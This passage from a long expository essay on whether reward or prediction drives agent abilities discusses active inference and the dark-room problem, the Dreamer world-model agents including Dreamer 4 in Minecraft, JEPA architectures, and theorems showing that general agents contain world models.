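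Repeated selection can produce something new. AlphaZero's openings, for example, combine legal moves that were available from the start in ways nobody had programmed. But selection needs some partial success to build on, and the small language model had none on the large star-shaped graphs until its trainers added easier graphs. Roitblat's objection is therefore strongest when the agent starts far from any success, and Silver and colleagues say little about how such an agent would get closer.

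Glukhov thinks no reward-trained agent could re-create inventions such as block codes, which protect data against transmission errors by adding a few check bits to each block. The simplest protection is to repeat every bit, and optimisation could find the best number of repetitions, but block codes are far more efficient.

The example is weaker than it looks. Correcting any single error in 4 bits of data takes 12 bits if everything is sent three times, but only 7 with a block code called the Hamming code. That code adds three check bits to the four data bits, and each check bit records whether some subset of the data has an odd number of ones. There are only 4,096 ways to choose the three subsets, and a program that tried them all and scored the results would find 24 that work. But somebody would first have to think of check bits and tell the program to search among them, so Roitblat's point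 about what designers supply still applies.

Glukhov also argues that reinforcement learning is behaviourism with stimuli, responses and reinforcement renamed as states, actions and reward. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by an animal's genes and its history of reinforcement, and gave its thoughts at most a secondary role. Silver and colleagues answer that their agents can construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that behaviourists never denied internal states either.

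The comparison is fair to the hypothesis, which explains abilities by environment and reward without specifying how the agent works. It is less fair to reinforcement learning as a whole. A planning rat and a model-free rat with the same history behave differently after eating in box C, so we can't predict what each will do just from knowing that both maximise reward. We also need to know how each one works.

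### Active inference

Active inference begins with surprise, defined as −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation o. Computing this exactly would mean adding up every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, explain that the agent instead minimises an upper bound on surprise, called variational free energy:

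F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − log P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s, and P(s|o) is the belief it should have after observing o. D_KL measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. The agent can reduce F by improving its beliefs, which lowers D_KL, or by acting to get observations that are probable under its model.

The theory puts goals into the model as preferences over observations. Suppose a rat's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. Using natural logarithms, finding food has a surprise of 0.11 and finding none has a surprise of 2.30. When the rat plans, it compares courses of action by their expected free energy, where lower is better:

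G = −E[log P(o)] − expected information gain

If the rat knows that the food is in B, it goes to B. If the food is equally likely to be in A or B and a sniff would reveal which, sniffing provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so the rat has a reason to sniff before choosing.

Sajid and colleagues tried this in FrozenLake, a small grid world used to test reinforcement-learning agents. With the reward removed, their active-inference agent still explored to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, a standard model-free method, didn't seek information. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, which tracks its uncertainty about the environment, behaved much like the active-inference agent, so seeking information doesn't require active inference.

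This is an unusual sense of prediction, because a hungry rat that expects food has to keep that expectation and act to make it come true, whereas a self-supervised network would correct its prediction.

### The dark room

Critics have repeatedly asked why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection.

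The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the variability of an agent's sensations from their long-run surprise under that model. Suppose a model assigns darkness a probability of 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 kinds of lit scene. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of 6.9, while each moment of a varied life outside has a surprise of 4.6. The dark room is therefore more surprising, even though it is perfectly predictable. A human doesn't expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) remarks.

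That answers the objection as it stands, but only because the model rates darkness as improbable. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), ask why the agent doesn't revise that estimate. After a week in the room, an agent that forecasts well would expect darkness. It would also expect to get hungrier and then die, but predicting hunger is not the same as wanting to eat. Perhaps some predictions, such as "I eat when I'm hungry", can't be revised, but people who fast or go on hunger strike seem to revise that one.

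Sun and Firestone also worry that theorists can always add a prediction to fit the behaviour. For example, a theorist could say that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still. They compare this to Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked that explanation as either false or empty.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that expectations differ in precision, meaning the agent's confidence in them. An expectation of adequate blood sugar has high innate precision, so when blood sugar falls, the animal eats instead of revising the expectation. A hunger striker's political commitment temporarily has higher precision. They say the theory becomes testable once we specify an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, since everything else must then follow from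 minimising long-term prediction error. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), add that an agent minimising error over the long term has a reason to leave the room and learn about the world.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), doubt that prediction is enough to explain behaviour. They imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay. If the explanation is that people also expect to see friends and go hiking, these "optimistic" expectations look like a list of the person's desires. Learning to make better predictions also seems a poor explanation for why a terminally ill patient takes a long-postponed trip, since the patient has little future left to predict.

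Their hardest case is a pessimistic prediction. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop him. He is trying to make his own prediction false, which is easy to explain if beliefs and desires are separate. The formal models can handle this too, because they contain both a forecast of what an action will lead to and a distribution of preferred outcomes. But the forecast works like a belief and the distribution works like a desire, and the theory was supposed to replace both with prediction. Even *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which considers the dark-room objection easy to dismiss, criticises the appeal to optimism, arguing that an agent whose normal habitat was dark would "optimistically" expect to sit in the dark.

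The dark room problem shows that avoiding surprise gives an agent no particular goal until evolution, learning or a designer has put one into its model, but it doesn't refute active inference.

### Is a preference a reward under another name?

Sajid and colleagues calculate preferences from a utility U(o), making P(o) proportional to e^U(o). Taking logarithms gives

log P(o) = U(o) − c

where c is the same for every outcome. Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected utility. The rat with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 values food at ln 9, or about 2.2, more than no food. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) makes practical use of this link. It describes learning a distribution of preferred outcomes from an expert's behaviour, which immediately supplies a reward function.

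Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between reward and preference is in one sense false, but they point to some differences. For example, an agent may try to match its preferred distribution of outcomes instead of seeking the outcome it most prefers. Suppose a rat's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9. If the rat maximises log P(o), it eats on every run, and the divergence D_KL between its outcomes and its preferences is 0.11. If it matches the distribution, it goes without food on one run in ten, and the divergence is zero. However, Sajid and colleagues note that some reinforcement-learning algorithms match distributions too.

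Their agents can also learn preferences from whatever they usually experience, and may settle into behaviour that earns very little reward by a designer's standards. A standard reinforcement-learning agent cannot change its reward in this way. This is a concern for anyone who hopes that prediction can replace reward, because an agent that comes to prefer the familiar may not prefer anything useful.

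*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows when active inference and reward maximisation lead to the same actions. In partially observed environments, the standard form of active inference can produce reward-maximising actions when planning one step ahead, but not further. A newer, recursive form can do so over any finite number of steps.

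Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise can't direct an agent towards arbitrary goals. It can direct an agent towards a goal such as checkmate if the agent's preferences give that outcome a high probability, but those preferences then act as a reward. Active inference is best understood as a way of writing reward into a predictive model, together with a built-in motive to gather information, so it doesn't show that prediction without preferences would be enough.

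### Which claims can we test?

Someone goes to a café every morning for coffee. Is this because coffee is rewarding, or do we call coffee rewarding because she goes? Sajid and colleagues use this example to accuse reward of circularity, and preferred observations have the same problem. It depends on what we mean by "driven by reward":

| Meaning of "driven by reward" | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
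|---|---|---|
| Some reward function fits the behaviour. | Conceptual | Nothing, because a reward for doing exactly what the agent did always fits. |
| A reward based on the latest step expresses the agent's goal. | A theorem, plus facts about the agent's preferences | Preferences that break one of the five axioms |
| High reward in this environment requires a certain ability. | Testable | An agent that lacks the ability and earns just as much |
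| Training on reward produced the ability. | Testable | The same ability in an agent trained without that reward |

Silver and colleagues expect many different simple rewards to produce similar abilities in a rich environment. They say this is a much stronger claim than that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, which they also accept. Researchers could test the stronger claim by rewarding some agents for collecting pebbles and others for saving battery power in the same rich environment, then checking whether both groups learn to remember, plan and cooperate.

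Internal rewards and preferences are harder to test because nobody can observe them directly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to defining intelligence as maximising an internal reward for avoiding surprise. An experimenter can still test a theory about an animal's preferences by measuring them in one situation and using the same preferences to predict its choices in another. If the experimenter can revise the preferences after seeing those choices, the theory can be made to fit any result.

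## What learning to predict observations adds to an agent

Researchers can find out what a training signal contributes by blocking it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The Dreamer agents suit this experiment because they learn from both reward and observations, which enter the network at separate points. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues have built four versions since 2019, all of which practise inside a learned world model.

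### How a Dreamer agent works

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present the third version, DreamerV3. Suppose it controls the robot in the maze. Each step goes as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates hₜ, a running summary of the episode, using the previous summary, the previous image code and the last action.
2. A dynamics predictor guesses the code of the next image from hₜ alone, before the image arrives.
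3. An encoder computes the actual code, zₜ, from the image xₜ and the summary.
4. A decoder redraws the image from hₜ and zₜ. Two smaller networks use the same information to predict the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ.

The summary hₜ includes which way the robot turned, so it distinguishes the two identical far junctions.

Training the world model minimises the sum of five terms:

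L = −ln p(xₜ) − ln p(rₜ) − ln p(cₜ) + max(1, D_dyn) + 0.1 × max(1, D_rep)

The first three terms are the errors in the redrawn image, the predicted reward and the predicted continuation. D_dyn and D_rep both measure the divergence between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's prediction of it. D_dyn trains the predictor to match the code, while D_rep, which has a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes closer to the prediction, so that they become easier to predict.

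Suppose the robot opens box B and the encoder produces the code for food with certainty, but the predictor gave that code a probability of only 0.1. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1 nat. Without this limit, training could favour codes that are easy to predict only because they contain little information about the image.

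The policy network (the actor) learns from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a state in the agent's recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. A value function (the critic) estimates the return beyond that point. The actor then learns by the policy gradient, as if the sequence had really happened. The training takes little computation because the world model doesn't need to generate images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, calculate that the second version, DreamerV2, trained on 468 billion imagined states per Atari game, roughly 10,000 times the number of inputs it received from the game.

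When DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it samples an action from the actor without simulating future steps. Its world model therefore influences that action through weights learned beforehand.

| Part of the agent | What trains it |
|---|---|
| Decoder | The images the agent observed |
| Dynamics predictor | The codes of the images that followed |
| Encoder and recurrent network | Images, codes, rewards and episode endings |
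| Reward predictor | The rewards the agent received |
| Actor and critic | Mostly the rewards that the model predicts in imagined sequences |

The encoder and the recurrent network determine which information the agent extracts from its observations and retains. Both networks learn from reward and from self-supervised prediction, so an experiment can compare how the two signals affect them.

### Blocking one signal at a time

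To block a signal, researchers stop its gradient before it reaches the encoder and recurrent network. If they block reward, for example, the reward predictor still learns to read reward from the agent's internal state, but it can no longer change what that state contains. Hafner and colleagues did this with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, and counted scores within 5% of each other as ties:

| Gradient blocked | Games with a higher score | Games with a lower score | Ties | Average score |
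|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Images | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average score is a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. Blocking the images made the agent fail almost completely, while blocking reward barely changed the average. Hafner and colleagues suggest that blocking reward helped in some games because a representation not tied to past rewards generalises better to new situations, but they did not test this explanation. An uncapped average of scores relative to a professional player's fell by nearly half when they blocked reward, but a few games with very high scores dominate that figure.

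Hafner and colleagues repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time blocking gradients from value prediction as well as reward prediction. The agent again depended mainly on reconstructing images. Reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. Earlier reinforcement-learning agents had often learned visual representations from reward and value alone.

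In all these experiments, reward still trained the actor and critic. It also affected which experience the agent collected, because the actor was playing the game. The results therefore show that a Dreamer agent can learn what to notice almost entirely from images, but they don't suggest that it could learn how to act without reward.

It also doesn't follow that every agent needs images as a training target. Removing the image gradients from DreamerV2 takes out a major part of an agent designed to learn from them. MuZero was designed to predict rewards and values instead, and it plays Atari very well.

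This is also an imperfect test of prediction, because the decoder reconstructs the current image from a state that already contains information about that image. That task is self-supervised, but it is closer to compression than to forecasting. The dynamics term does the forecasting, and neither experiment removed it.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

The fourth version separates the signals in time. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. The player has to cut wood to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, then find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds.

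DreamerV3 had already found diamonds without human data. It played for 100 million steps with simplified crafting controls and received a reward for each of 12 milestones, and by the end it found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. Dreamer 4 never touched the game during training. Its data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with their actions and a log of game events. Training had three phases:

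1. **Prediction.** One network learned to compress video frames by reconstructing them with up to 90% of the image hidden. A second, with 1.6 billion weights, learned to predict the compressed frames that follow from earlier frames and actions. Reward played no part.
2. **Cloning.** The second network received a task, such as "mine iron ore", and learned to predict the contractors' next actions and whether they would complete the task. It also went on predicting video.
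3. **Reward in imagination.** Hafner and colleagues froze the network and trained only the small parts that choose actions and estimate value. The world model generated sequences of play, the reward predictor scored them, and the policy learned from the scores. A penalty kept it close to the cloned policy.

The reward in the third phase is itself a prediction, because the play is imagined and no one can check whether the player really obtained any iron. If the model predicts success too readily, the policy will learn bad habits. To reduce this risk, Hafner and colleagues trained the video predictions in the second phase on an unselected sample of play, because a sample of successful play would have made the model overpredict success. They also prevented the video predictions from using the task. Otherwise the model might learn that a player with the task "mine diamond" tends to find one,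 and predict a diamond whatever the agent did. That mistake would be much like the one in the example of the prize and the frog.

Each agent then played 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds, starting with nothing. The last column gives the average time the agent took to get an iron pickaxe in the episodes where it got one.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Minutes to iron pickaxe |
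|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 29.1 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% | 31.1 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% | 17.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 13.3 |

Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, had learned from general images and text before the researchers trained it to copy the contractors.

Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, although both agents learned to act by copying. The agents differed in their data as well as their training objective. The agent that started from scratch was trained only on the parts of the recordings where a contractor completed one of the tasks, while the world model had learned from all of them. The world model also kept learning to predict video and reward during the cloning phase. But the ability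 to use the extra data is itself a benefit of prediction, since a recording of someone wandering aimlessly is a poor example to imitate yet still shows how water flows and what happens when a player hits a tree.

Gemma 3 gave the agent a worse start than the world model trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, even though Gemma's training had used far more data and computing power. But the world model was trained on the same game the agent would play, so the result supports predicting observations from the agent's own environment. It can't show that predicting video is generally more useful than predicting text.

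Training with reward in imagination added little to skills that the cloned agent already had. The success rate rose by less than a percentage point for stone pickaxes, but from 16.9% to 29.0% for iron pickaxes, which the agent also made almost four minutes sooner. It obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes, while none of the cloned agents obtained any. These results fit with the effect of reward on language models that could already solve some of their problems, where it made partial abilities more reliable.

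People also gave the agent a fixed list of tasks to follow during the test, starting with collecting ten logs, making twenty planks and building a crafting table, so Dreamer 4 did not have to work out the route to a diamond. When Hafner and colleagues cloned an agent from the world model without giving it any tasks, it made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. Knowing the next step therefore mattered about as much as having learned to predict the game.

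### How much must the agent know about its own actions?

Most video has no record of anyone's actions, and a model trained only on such video is of limited use for planning. To find out how many action labels a world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of video but withheld the actions for most of it. They rated its forecasts on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them.

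With actions for only 100 hours of video, the model reached 85% on a measure that compares individual pixels and 100% on one that compares image structure. With actions for 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%. Apparently a network needs a lot of video to learn how the world changes, but far less to learn which key does what.

In a harder test, the model received action labels only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. It had to predict the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two dimensions with different scenery and materials that it had seen only in unlabelled video. It still reached 76% and 80%. These scores measure the model's predictions, not an agent's play, but they make it more plausible that a robot could learn much of what it needs from ordinary video.

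A plausible prediction can still be wrong about what an action does. Hafner and colleagues asked a human player to carry out 16 tasks inside several world models, which generated every frame in response to the player's mouse and keyboard. The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that the player had never built. People who place a few blocks do often go on to build something, so the structure was a reasonable guess about a typical recording, but it misrepresented the effect of placing a block.

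Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes changes items in the player's inventory for no reason.

### When the important thing is tiny

The main weakness of reconstruction is that it treats every pixel alike. Suppose a small light above one of the boxes shows where the food is, and it covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in the robot's 64 by 64 image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out the light adds at most 4 to the total squared error. Getting every other pixel wrong by 0.05, which a person would hardly notice, adds about 10. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its error more by drawing the walls more accurately than by drawing the light, even though the light is the only thing in the image that matters.

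Hafner and colleagues suspected this problem in Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. It was the one Atari game in which DreamerV2 did clearly worse than model-free agents. But DreamerV3, which also reconstructs images, later scored 940,631 in the same game, more than MuZero's 775,304. Hafner and colleagues explain that fine details are easier to keep when training only weakly penalizes unpredictable codes, as DreamerV3's small D_rep term does. A static background should also help, because once the network can reproduce it perfectly, most of the remaining error comes from the ball.

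Moving backgrounds are much harder. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the plain backgrounds of 20 simulated control tasks with videos of cars driving. Their version of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6 points, compared with 47.9 for random actions. The published average with plain backgrounds was 739.6. With the video backgrounds, the model's reconstructions showed the traffic but left out the body it was supposed to control.

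Their own agent, MuDreamer, averaged 517.0 with the traffic and 784.7 without it. It has the same general design as DreamerV3, but the decoder no longer affects what the network learns. The network learns instead by predicting rewards, values, and the action the agent has just taken. Predicting the action directs the network towards what the agent controls, because the cars in the background provide no information about how the agent moved its leg.

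This solution again relies partly on reward. With plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's average score fell to 628.8 without value prediction, 648.0 without action prediction, and 505.4 without either. An agent that learns what to notice from reward and value may struggle when reward is rare. In a task that rewarded the agent only for successfully swinging up a pole, MuDreamer scored 582.0 with a plain background, against DreamerV3's 792.9, and MuDreamer scored zero with the traffic background. That is only one task, but one would expect learning from images to work better than learning from reward and value in such cases.

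### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Another response keeps self-supervised prediction and changes what the network predicts. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets it out, the network encodes both the context x and the target y, then predicts the code of the target:

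z_x = f(x), z_y = f(y), ẑ_y = g(z_x, c)

L = d(ẑ_y, z_y)

Here f is the encoder, g is the predictor, c is any extra information such as the robot's action, and d measures distance. Suppose x is the view down a corridor and y is the view one step later. A pixel predictor is penalised for every stain on the wall that it fails to reproduce. A JEPA can leave the stains out of its codes, so it doesn't have to predict them.

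But the encoder can also leave out everything else by turning every image into the same code, which makes the predictor always right and L zero. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) describes preventing this collapse as a central problem in designing such models. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists several remedies. One model uses an encoder already trained by another method, while others add terms to the loss that push the codes to vary. Pixel reconstruction avoids the problem because a decoder can't reconstruct different images from the same code.

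A JEPA can also plan without any training on reward. The user gives it a picture of the desired result, which it encodes. It then predicts the code of the result of each of several action sequences and picks the sequence whose predicted code is closest to the picture's. Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans a robot arm's movements towards goal images in this way. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also trains a JEPA world model from pixels with no reward.

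The weights in such a system are trained without reward, but the agent uses the distance to the goal in place of a reward when it chooses an action. This distance can also be misleading. Zhu notes that JEPA-style encoders may use only the current observation. In the maze, such an encoder gives both far junctions the same code, so a robot given a picture of the right-hand junction as its goal could go to either one.

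### Comparing the two in 2026

Several experiments have changed what the agent predicts while keeping most of the agent the same. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared two models on a task with a simulated point moving on a plane. Both used the same predictive network, but one predicted the future observation and the other predicted an encoding of that observation. The advantage of predicting encodings grew as the observations became noisier and the plans longer, and it was largest when reaching the goal took 25 steps. Random noise is unpredictable, so a model trained to predict it makes errors that build up over a long plan.

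*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reconstruction loss in a DreamerV3 agent with one that matches the agent's internal state to the encoded image. The new loss makes each feature of the state correlate with its counterpart in the image code and with none of the others. This prevents collapse by penalising constant features, which correlate with nothing. On 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, the new agent did about as well as DreamerV3, and it trained 1.59 times faster because it did not have to reconstruct images. It did substantially better on tasks in which the researchers had shrunk the important objects, in one case to a third of their normal size.

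R2-Dreamer's loss compares the state with the current image, so like the decoder it replaces, it doesn't predict future images. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict the code of the next image from everything that had happened so far. They tested it in four 3D environments where it had to explore rooms and remember what it had seen. It did much better than both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer with networks of the same size and the same amount of experience.

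When they changed the target from the next image to the current one and kept everything else the same, nearly all of the advantage disappeared. This is the most direct evidence here that predicting the future adds something beyond a good description of the present. An agent can describe what it sees now without remembering an object it passed a moment ago, but predicting what it will see next may require that memory. To see what the agents retained, Bredis and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the trained agents' internal states. Important objects persisted in the images decoded from the new agent, while in those from DreamerV3 they appeared briefly and faded.

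The advantage depended on the task. On standard control problems, where a few frames show nearly everything the agent needs, predicting the next code only matched DreamerV3. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) also made the comparison fairer by adding a latent prediction objective to models that reconstruct their input, since an agent can do both. It drew no general conclusion in favour of JEPA or against reconstruction.

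Better forecasts don't guarantee better behaviour either. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with lower prediction error sometimes controlled an agent worse, and examines the same mismatch in LeWorldModel. A forecast can be right about nearly everything in a scene but wrong about the one object the plan depends on. Predicting codes can make this less likely by discarding irrelevant detail, but a code that is easy to predict may leave out information the task requires.

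### LeCun's bet

LeCun draws a much broader conclusion from the case for predicting representations. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks large language models are useful and handle symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. In November 2025, after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the company he was leaving. He raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI, which aims to build world models that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

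LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest language model learns from all the text online. A child does take in an enormous amount of visual data. But the case for JEPA is that much of what a camera records isn't worth predicting, so the amount of data alone isn't a measure of how much the child learns. Text leaves out a great deal about the physical world, but some of what it leaves out is irrelevant detail, such as stains on walls.

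Dreamer 4 offers some evidence both for and against LeCun's view. Its video model was a better starting point than Gemma 3 for playing Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as LeCun might have expected. But Gemma's training on general images and text raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 11.2%. And Dreamer 4 learned its compressed frames by reconstructing pixels, the method LeCun wants to replace.

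## Whether agents trained only on reward learn to predict anyway

The Dreamer agents can predict because their designers train them to. An agent trained only on reward might also learn to predict, or it might not need to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can react to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a model if it does well at a wide enough range of long-term goals. Anyone who watches such an agent's choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment, however the agent was trained.

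### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe in full. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. A world model here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three.

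The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve half the time.

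A choice between alternatives reveals something about the odds. If a competent robot tries the repair itself, the repair can't be much less likely to succeed than the search for an engineer. The proof turns this into a measurement. Suppose the floor at the first junction of the maze is slippery, so a left turn takes the robot into the left arm with probability P and otherwise into the right arm. The robot has to make this turn 10 times, coming back to the junction each time, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

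- It sounds its horn first, and then at most k of the turns take it into the left arm.
- It flashes its light first, and then more than k of them do.

If P is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 left-arm arrivals is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. A perfect robot therefore flashes its light for every k up to 6 and sounds its horn from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. We can get this estimate from the robot's first action, without looking inside it or watching it turn. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

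An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two subgoals, reaching the junction and seeing the outcome, and the signal at the start adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. The bound is loose for a perfect agent, whose switching point lies within one attempt of the true average, so its error at depth 51 is at most 1/25, or 0.04.

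Even a poor agent must learn a lot about its environment if its goals are long. With δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet the error bound still falls to 0.1 at depth 501. Rare events are an exception, because the agent can treat them as impossible and stay within the bound. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability.

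The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. To reach a state on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get there. It picks the same one of two actions whether their chances of reaching the state are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on P. Their proof considers an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

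The goals in the main proof are in effect bets on how often something will happen, so it is not very surprising that an agent needs to know frequencies to do well at them. But the maintenance robot's choice has the same structure, and so do many ordinary decisions about whether to keep trying or do something else. The proof uses only a small set of goals, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every possible one.

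### Recovering what an agent had learned

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
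|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. Making the goals deeper eventually stopped helping, probably because the agents had no more knowledge to reveal. In 10,000 steps, each of the 100 state-action pairs comes up about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the error in the last row.

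However, these agents had been built to learn a model from their observations and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent trained on reward would learn one.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If it can choose at random, the theorem still holds for δ below ½, but the guarantee is weaker. For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the bound at depth 51 rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. The proof fails at δ = ½ because an agent that chooses between the horn and the light by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices carry no information.

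The other assumption is that the agent can see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that never knows where it is can wander at random and will eventually make all the turns it needs. Only its first decision, between horn and light, matters, and it can't make that decision well without knowing P.

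Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks alike can be perfect without knowing anything about that world. A time penalty might also invalidate the result. A robot in a maze with two identical junctions usually has to get somewhere soon and recognise that it has arrived, so the extension is less useful there than it first seems.

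Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. Written out in full, the original goal with 25 attempts lists more than 33 million possible orders of success and failure. His version has just two alternatives, such as one left turn that works or three in a row that fail. These are equally likely when P is about 0.32, so if a perfect agent bets on the single success, P must be at least that high. Varying the numbers of successes and failures narrows P down.

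### How much does one goal require?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that a general agent's policy must contain the information in a world model, but the network need not represent the probabilities explicitly. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could compute the probabilities from it, although they appear nowhere in the table. The agent also doesn't have to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent, so it doesn't show whether reward, prediction or a designer made it competent.

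Whether we can recover a world model from an agent's choices depends heavily on how general the agent is. A rat whose only goal is to find food in B can follow the rule "left, then right", which is equally good whether the left turn works 90% or 60% of the time. The rat would behave the same way in many different mazes, so we can't recover a world model from its choices.

Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under some strong assumptions, a good controller responds in a fixed way to each state. The theorem is often taken to show that anything which controls a system well must be a model of it, but the response could be the same in every state, and few people would call that a model.

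Silver and colleagues would answer that a single reward in a rich environment creates many subgoals. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, because it applies to agents that are given each goal from outside and must do well at all of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on a single reward produces an agent that can predict.

### MuZero's narrow model

MuZero is a good place to look, because its designers gave it a model and left reward to determine what the model contains. One network turns the observations so far into an internal state. A second takes this state and a possible action, and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward. A third reads a value and a policy from each state. In training, the program imagines five steps along a sequence of actions that it really took, and adjusts all three networks to match three targets:

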